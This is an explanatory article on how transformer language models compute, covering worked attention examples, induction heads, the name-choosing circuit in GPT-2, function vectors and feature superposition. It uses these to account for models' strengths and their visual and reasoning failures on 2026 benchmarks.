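# How circuits, attention and high-dimensional geometry explain what language models can and cannot do

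## How a transformer computes its next word

A large language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all are now transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Engineers choose the design, but training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by adjusting them until the model gives high probability to text that people wrote. So nobody writes down how the finished model adds two numbers or recalls a capital city, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

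The words "The cat sat" are enough to show the whole machine at work.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Vaswani and colleagues used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Suppose each of the three words here is one token, though a rare word might take several.

Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It had 512 entries in the original transformer, and large models had reached tens of thousands by 2021. One can picture a vector as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The model compares two arrows by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. The dot product is large when two long arrows point the same way, zero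 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is wider than a right angle. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction.

The model also needs information about word order, because attention alone doesn't account for it. If the inputs to plain self-attention are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way, a property that *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out formally. Vaswani and colleagues supplied this information by adding to each embedding a second vector of sine and cosine values that vary with position.

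There are now three vectors, one per token. From here to the end, each position keeps a running vector that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. A layer has two parts, an attention part that moves information between positions and an MLP part that works on each position separately:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Modern models also rescale the vector before each part uses it, which these formulas omit. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, repeats this through 96 layers. At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

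### Attention, worked by hand

The model predicts the fourth word using only the residual stream at "sat", so any information from "cat" must reach that position to affect the prediction. Attention is the only part of the network that can move it there.

The work falls to attention heads, which run side by side in each layer. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The head turns the scores into weights and outputs the weighted average of the values. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

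Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, so QKᵀ is a table of every query's dot product with every key. dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, so each query's weights are positive and add up to 1.

This example uses invented numbers. A tiny attention head has dₖ = 4, so √dₖ = 2, and its query at "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

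| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| sat | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The fifth column sums to 11.11, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.91). Two thirds of the weight falls on "cat". Another matrix maps this short vector back to full width, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at "sat".

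The same head also runs at "The" and "cat", where a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. Softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so "The" can attend only to itself. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the word it was supposed to predict.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps attention from concentrating too heavily on one token. Without it, "cat" would take 87% of the weight in this example instead of 67%. Real queries are longer (64 numbers in the original model), and longer vectors tend to give larger dot products. If the entries are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ. Without scaling, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that small changes to the model's parameters then barely alter the output, which gives training little information about how to adjust them.

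Averaging also loses information, because many different sets of values could have produced (0.33, 0.91). In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged this loss of "effective resolution" and used eight heads per layer partly to counteract it. Elhage and colleagues later showed that each head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit sets how much weight each position gets, and its OV circuit sets what the head copies from there.

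### MLP layers and the output

Once attention has brought in information from elsewhere, the MLP part processes the vector at each position. In the original design the formula is

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The numbers in the middle, after the max, are the MLP neurons. The original model had 2,048 of them per layer, four times the width of its residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present a helpful way to read the formula, in which each neuron pairs a pattern with a response. The dot product of x with the neuron's column of W₁ measures how well the pattern matches. The neuron then adds its row of W₂ to the residual stream, in proportion to the match. One can imagine a neuron that becomes active at a verb of posture such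 as "sat" and adds a vector that favors prepositions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "sat" by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only "on", "down" and "purple", with scores of 3, 2 and −2, the probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The program picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

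A transformer computes each next word in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, whether the word is obvious or the answer to a hard sum. The usual way to get more computation from a model is to have it write more tokens. This is one reason current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

Since each part only adds to the residual stream, the score for "on" is a sum of one term from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP layer. This split is exact if the final rescaling is held fixed. The embedding's term can reflect little more than which words tend to follow which, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of "Obama" following "Barack". The sum is a natural place to start looking for the parts behind a prediction, but it shows only direct effects. A head may add nothing directly to the score for "on" and still be essential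 because a later layer depends on its output.

### Terms for taking a model apart

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this word is a verb" or "this text is in French". A feature often corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, in which case the dot product of the stream with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Models may represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition and makes the directions hard to find by inspection. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

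Researchers test whether a part of the model matters by changing it and seeing how the prediction changes. In ablation, they remove the part, for instance by setting a head's output to zero. Ferrando and colleagues describe doing the same to the input. If "cat" is deleted, the change in the probability of "on" estimates how much "cat" mattered. In patching, researchers replace the part's value with its value from a run on another text. Suppose a model continues "The cat" with "sits" and "The cats" with "sit". If moving one head's output from the second run into the first changes the continuation to "sit", that output carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others in producing a particular output.

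### What needs explaining in late 2026

The machinery above is a few matrix multiplications, an average and a maximum, repeated many times. Models built on it now do research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved 372 long-standing problems out of 4,000 it gave them. The average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s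 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it about a day later.

Four days after that release, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test on which the best models still make mistakes. Most people can answer its questions without any special knowledge. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and 18 models took it. The five best gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants. Among all 18, the gap between what a model could do at its best and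 what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that errs at random on 3% of tries will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also favors questions that models get wrong. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, so a 3% error rate on this exam does not imply the same rate on easy questions in general. Still, the top five models solved every group of questions when one success in four tries was enough, which suggests that they have the ability but sometimes fail to use it.

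Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Two other benchmarks from the same autumn fit this pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at visual puzzles and traced 53% to misreading something plainly in the picture, such as size or facing direction, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer what the picture left implicit. For 61.8% of the counting tasks in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models tested failed on all three runs. These results are from before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was added.

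Different companies' models also tend to fail in the same way. On puzzles that five or more models got wrong in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. This is probably not a coincidence. The models have much in common, including the transformer design and much of their training, and either may be the cause. Images make the cause harder to identify, because a model must first convert patches of a picture into vectors, and detail lost at that stage never reaches the layers described here. But models also failed some of the exam's text questions, on tasks such as following a symbolic rule exactly, and image conversion can't explain those failures.

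Researchers explain this mix of strength and weakness in four main ways. Some point to circuits. In their view, a model succeeds at a task when training has produced a set of attention heads and neurons that carries it out, and fails when that set is missing, incomplete or overridden by another. Others attribute both abilities and errors to the way a model arranges many features as directions and curves in a space with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. A third group uses the attention formula to work out mathematically what weighted averages, repeated through a fixed number of layers, can compute. The fourth explanation is that weights capable of the task often exist, but training on finite data settles on different ones.

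## The view that abilities come from circuits of attention heads and neurons

Researchers who explain models by their circuits can read every weight, record every intermediate value and rerun a sentence with one component changed. Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda, who developed much of this approach together at Anthropic, aim to use this access to recover the algorithms that models learn in training. Someone who knew a model's algorithm could predict its behavior on untested inputs, including those on which it will fail.

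The work would also carry over from one model to the next if different models learn the same circuits. Olah's earlier research on image classifiers suggested that they do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) recounts that several differently designed networks had the same families of neurons, and that the same circuits seemed to produce them. Olah and colleagues warned that if circuits did not recur, the field would resemble anatomy in a world where every species had a completely unrelated body plan.

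### Splitting a head into two matrices

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the attention formula so that queries, keys and values drop out of it. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the position where a head is working, and xⱼ the stream at that position or an earlier one. The query is W_Q xᵢ and the key is W_K xⱼ, so their dot product is

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Scaling and softmax turn these scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ. With values W_V xⱼ and an output matrix W_O, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

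Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK and W_OV are the head's QK and OV circuits, and researchers can study them separately. Individual queries and keys have no fixed meaning, since rotating W_Q and W_K together would change all of them without changing the head's behavior. Both matrices are as wide as the residual stream, but their rank cannot exceed the size of the head. If the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, a head copies from at most 64 directions and writes to at most 64, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream.

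In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, each head reads only the token embeddings, so Elhage and colleagues could multiply its weight matrices into two tables. One gives the attention score between every pair of tokens, and the other gives each attended token's effect on the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to understand. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to.

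The tables also explain a type of mistake. To favor "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", a head must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Because neither table covers all three tokens at once, the head also favors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. They did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions, and they expected other components to partly mask them in larger models.

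Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, made a model small enough to draw, with one attention head and vectors of two numbers. After each plus sign, the model had to output the most recent even number. In the drawing, the keys for even numbers lie close to the queries for the plus sign, and the keys for odd numbers lie elsewhere. The value of the chosen number then moves the residual stream into the region that produces the right digit.

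### How two heads make an induction head

A head in the second layer reads a stream to which the first layer has already added. The stream at position j is now the original embedding xⱼ plus terms such as W_OV¹ xₖ, where k is a position that a first-layer head attended to from j. Substituting this into the score formula for a second-layer head gives a new term:

xᵢᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ xₖ

The superscripts mark the layer. The second head's attention to position j depends on the token at position k, because the first head has changed the key. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the query instead. In V-composition, it changes the value, so information moves in two steps and the pair behaves like one extra head with the matrix W_OV² W_OV¹. Such pairs could in principle attend to the subject of the previous clause, for example.

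Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model and found that the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which they named induction heads. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Given [A][B] … [A], it predicts [B].

The text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs" illustrates this, assuming each word is one token. In a simplified picture, the stream at each position has one slot for the token itself and another, initially empty, for the token before it.

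The first-layer head attends from each position to the previous one and writes the identity of the token it finds there into the second slot, so the stream at "Dursley" also holds "Mrs". The induction head then runs at the final "Mrs", where its QK circuit compares the current token with the second slot at every position. In this invented example, a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | Token before it, written by layer 1 | Score | Weight |
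|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | saw | Dursley | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Mrs | saw | 0 | 0.02 |

The OV circuit copies from the first slot of the position with the most weight, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word. The procedure uses the identity of "Dursley" only for copying, so it works for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

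A single attention layer can't do this because its scores depend only on the two tokens involved and their positions, and the embedding of "Dursley" doesn't record that "Mrs" came before it. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, also builds the circuit in another way, called Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

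### Induction heads in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 transformers at many points during training. The small ones had one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4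 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The models' predictions also changed in the way induction heads should cause. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

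Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because they share some other cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by changing the models. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which lets a single layer carry out induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a single head. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

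The evidence was weaker for large models, mainly because nobody had run the ablations. Large models have more heads and each run takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the model. MLPs also make ablations harder to interpret, since removing a head can disrupt neurons that depended on its usual output. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 saved versions of each large model, too few to time the changes precisely. They acknowledged that the bump might mark the point at which models learn to combine layers in general, and that induction heads might be only one result of this.

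Some attention heads in a 13-billion-parameter model seem to match by similarity instead of identity. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Matching by similarity would make induction useful for far more than literal repetition.

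In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tested how much the simple description leaves out by replacing the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealized ones. An exact previous-token pattern prevented 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. An idealized induction pattern recovered only about 65%, plus another 10% when it could match two tokens in a row.

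Later work has started to explain why the change is so sudden. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within a space of 19 dimensions. Three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head, and the training time needed for it to appear grows with the square of the context length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the theory to a wider family of tasks, including k-hop induction, in which a model chains several lookups. When several circuits could solve the same task, the random starting weights determined which one training produced, so we may not find the same circuits in every model.

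### A circuit for choosing the right name

Induction is a narrow skill, and its circuit needs only two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a less artificial task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was on average 3.56 higher, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name.

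Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using a method they named path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later components. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the input. In total, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

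| Class | What the heads do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | With attention fixed on one name, that name reached the top five predictions over 95% of the time (average head: under 20%) |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores | With the output's sign reversed, the name reached the top five 98% of the time (average head: 12%) |
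| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" | Patching their route to the name movers' queries moved attention back toward the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first | On random tokens, they attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token |
| Previous-token heads | Write "John" into the stream at the next token | Path patching showed an effect through the induction heads' keys |
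| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first | On repeated random sequences, they matched and copied as expected |
| Backup name movers | Copy names when the name movers are missing | After removal of all name movers, the score difference fell only 5% |

Together the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. The induction heads unexpectedly help signal where the first "John" was, rather than predicting a repeated word. When Wang and colleagues patched in false information about that position from the induction and duplicate-token heads, they reproduced at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position reproduced less than 8%. So a head's behavior on repeated random text does not fully determine what it does elsewhere.

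Wang and colleagues tested the whole account by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average output. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original score difference, though the circuit failed their hardest test of completeness. The circuit also explains only the attention side of the computation. The MLP layers were left running during the test, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

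The backup heads illustrate a general problem with ablation. If removing a component changes little, the component may be unimportant, or another may have taken over its function. Wang and colleagues suspected that randomly switching off parts of GPT-2 during training had encouraged this redundancy.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict an error. Since the model rules out the name that appears twice, it should make mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the rate fell to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the circuit view, although Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

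Researchers still commonly use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, perhaps because it counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked "Mary" above every other token, not just above "John".

### Learning a task from examples

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from examples in the prompt, which is more specific than falling loss. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model answers "slow". Induction heads don't obviously explain this, since "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt.

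Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that encode which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A head scored well if this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a 2021 model with 448 heads, they added up the ten best heads' average outputs on a given task and called the sum a function vector.

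Adding this one vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers made the model do the task without any examples. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The tests used only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, so the figures measure how well the vector triggers an ability the models already have.

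The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 67.7%. But the effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vectors in late layers. They concluded that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. So the ten heads explain how the model identifies the task, but not how it finds the opposite of "fast".

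In-context learning now had two candidate causes. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran some of the large-model ablations that Olsson and colleagues had lacked, using Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They gave each model examples with meaningless labels. For instance, "X H X H" might be labelled "Foo" because it repeats, while "Z E W F" would be labelled "Bar".

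Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B labeled 91.3% of such sequences correctly. Removing the 3% of heads with the strongest induction behavior cut accuracy to 51.5%, about chance, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it to 79.7%. Keeping the induction heads but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones cut accuracy to 58.7%. A second task used labels for pairs such as a fruit and an animal, and no example shared a word with the query in the same role. Accuracy on this task fell from 99.4% to 69.4%, which suggests that the heads also match by category.

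Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion after comparing induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They ranked all heads on each behavior and took the top 2%. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the function vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the strongest induction heads may also remove heads that carry task information.

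To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the same name for the two abilities these measures test.

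Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova's models had to choose a label that was already in the prompt, which suits copying, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks required a word that wasn't there. Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking test also doesn't show which kind of head was responsible. Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so blocking attention to those answers could disable both function vector heads and induction heads. Induction heads do appear to be essential for tasks that consist of continuing a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, and badly hurt a 3-billion-parameter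 model.

Models may also learn induction as a step toward function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models from the Pythia family through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads began as strong induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Perhaps learning induction makes the more complex skill easier to learn, or perhaps those heads do both jobs and only look less like induction heads as their attention spreads. Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation, because function vector heads with little induction behavior still matter a great deal. Researchers could test it by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

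Newer work has made these heads easier to find but has not shown that every model depends on them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies them by how far their output on a task departs from their usual average, which avoids patching every head in turn. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that function vectors work mainly when researchers extract them at the colon before an answer, where the model has to perform the task. In the same study, function vectors did not work in Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt contained no examples. Those models may represent tasks in another form, or the method may have picked the wrong heads.

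## The view that abilities and errors depend on how concepts share dimensions

The function vector for antonyms suggests that a single direction in the residual stream can represent a whole task. Researchers who explain models by their geometry think models represent most concepts as directions too, and that circuits read their inputs and write their results along them. Superposition makes many of these directions overlap. These researchers think the overlaps limit how much a model of a given size can do and cause some of its mistakes.

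### Concepts as directions

The idea goes back to vectors for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite this as evidence that concepts are directions. If "king" is royal + male and "queen" is royal + female, then replacing male with female turns "king" into "queen".

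The linear representation hypothesis extends this from words to a model's other internal vectors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

Here h(x) is an internal vector for the text x, wⱼ is the direction of feature j, and ρⱼ(x) is how strongly the text has that feature. Researchers usually assume that most of the ρⱼ(x) are zero for any one text, since most features are unrelated to it. A recipe, for example, is rarely about tax law.

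Park and colleagues gave a precise version in 2024 for concepts with two values, such as English or French. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), their definition requires that moving along one concept's direction not change the probabilities of unrelated concepts.

Park and colleagues also had to decide what counts as perpendicular, because the angle between two concepts depends on the choice of coordinates. A model's output depends only on dot products between its final vector and the unembedding vectors. Multiplying the final vectors by an invertible matrix and the unembedding vectors by its inverse transpose changes the angles within each set but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues used what they called the causal inner product, which, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), puts reading a concept and steering by it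 into one geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in the representations they treat as the same.

Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, fixed vectors that researchers use to read a concept from a model's activations by dot product. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that separated true statements from false ones across many topics. Some quantities, however, lie along curves rather than a single direction.

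*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a partial reason to think that the choice of features isn't arbitrary, even though any vector can be split into a sum in endless ways. It compares features to the words in a dictionary. If the situations to describe cover every combination of words, then a dictionary with even one word fewer that still describes everything perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. Similarly, if the true features combine freely enough, any smaller set that still describes every vector must use clearly more features for some of them.

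### How many directions fit

A space with m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but models appear to need many more. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) reports that researchers identified about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

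A space can hold far more directions that are almost perpendicular to one another than exactly perpendicular. If two vectors each have m entries, set to +1/√m or −1/√m by coin flips, both have length 1. Their dot product is a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m, which mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 1/√m in size. In 4,000 dimensions that is about 0.016, which puts the vectors about 1 degree from perpendicular.

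Large overlaps between such vectors are extremely rare. A standard probability bound shows that a space of m dimensions can hold about e^(mε²/4) of them with no overlap above ε. For 4,000 dimensions, this guarantees about 22,000 vectors when ε is 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when ε is 0.2. This exponential growth is why a model might store millions of features in a few thousand dimensions.

The overlaps can't all be zero, however. For v vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with v larger than m, the largest overlap is at least

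√((v − m) / (m(v − 1)))

The proof starts with a v × v table of every dot product, including each vector's with itself. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to v. At most m of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared entries, is at least v²/m. The diagonal entries contribute v to that sum, so the v(v − 1) off-diagonal entries contribute at least v(v − m)/m. Their average square is therefore at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)), and the largest square can't be below the average.

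For 50,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, the bound is √(46,000 / (4,000 × 49,999)), or about 0.015. Adding more vectors barely raises it, since it never exceeds 1/√4,000, about 0.016. But in m dimensions, all pairs can meet the bound only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, or about 8 million here.

An overlap of 0.015 between two features causes little interference, but interference from many features adds up. Suppose a model reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction while 50 other features are active at strength 1, each overlapping with it by 0.015. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the error is typically about 0.11. If the signs are all the same, the error is 0.75, compared with a signal of 1 from a feature that is fully present. So this kind of storage works only when few features are active at once.

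### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see whether they would accept interference in exchange for more features. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze them into m numbers, with m less than n, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

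ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same directions to write and read features. Training minimizes the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The ReLU makes all the difference. Without it, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as features get directions of full length, and the second grows as those directions overlap. In a linear network, overlap adds at least as much to the second sum as it removes from the first, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, if only feature i is active, at strength 1, the second sum has ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)² in place of the squared overlap. Negative overlaps then add nothing to the sum, and a slightly negative bⱼ cancels small positive ones as well.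 Serious errors occur only when several features are active together, which happens less often as the features get sparser.

With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

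Elhage and colleagues then tried 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features split into small groups that formed regular shapes, and features in different groups didn't interfere with each other.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Overlaps within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
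| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Mixed |

The first three shapes have only negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes when one feature is active. Several of the shapes also solve an old physics problem about how repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. In other runs, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones, so most of the interference fell where it would rarely matter.

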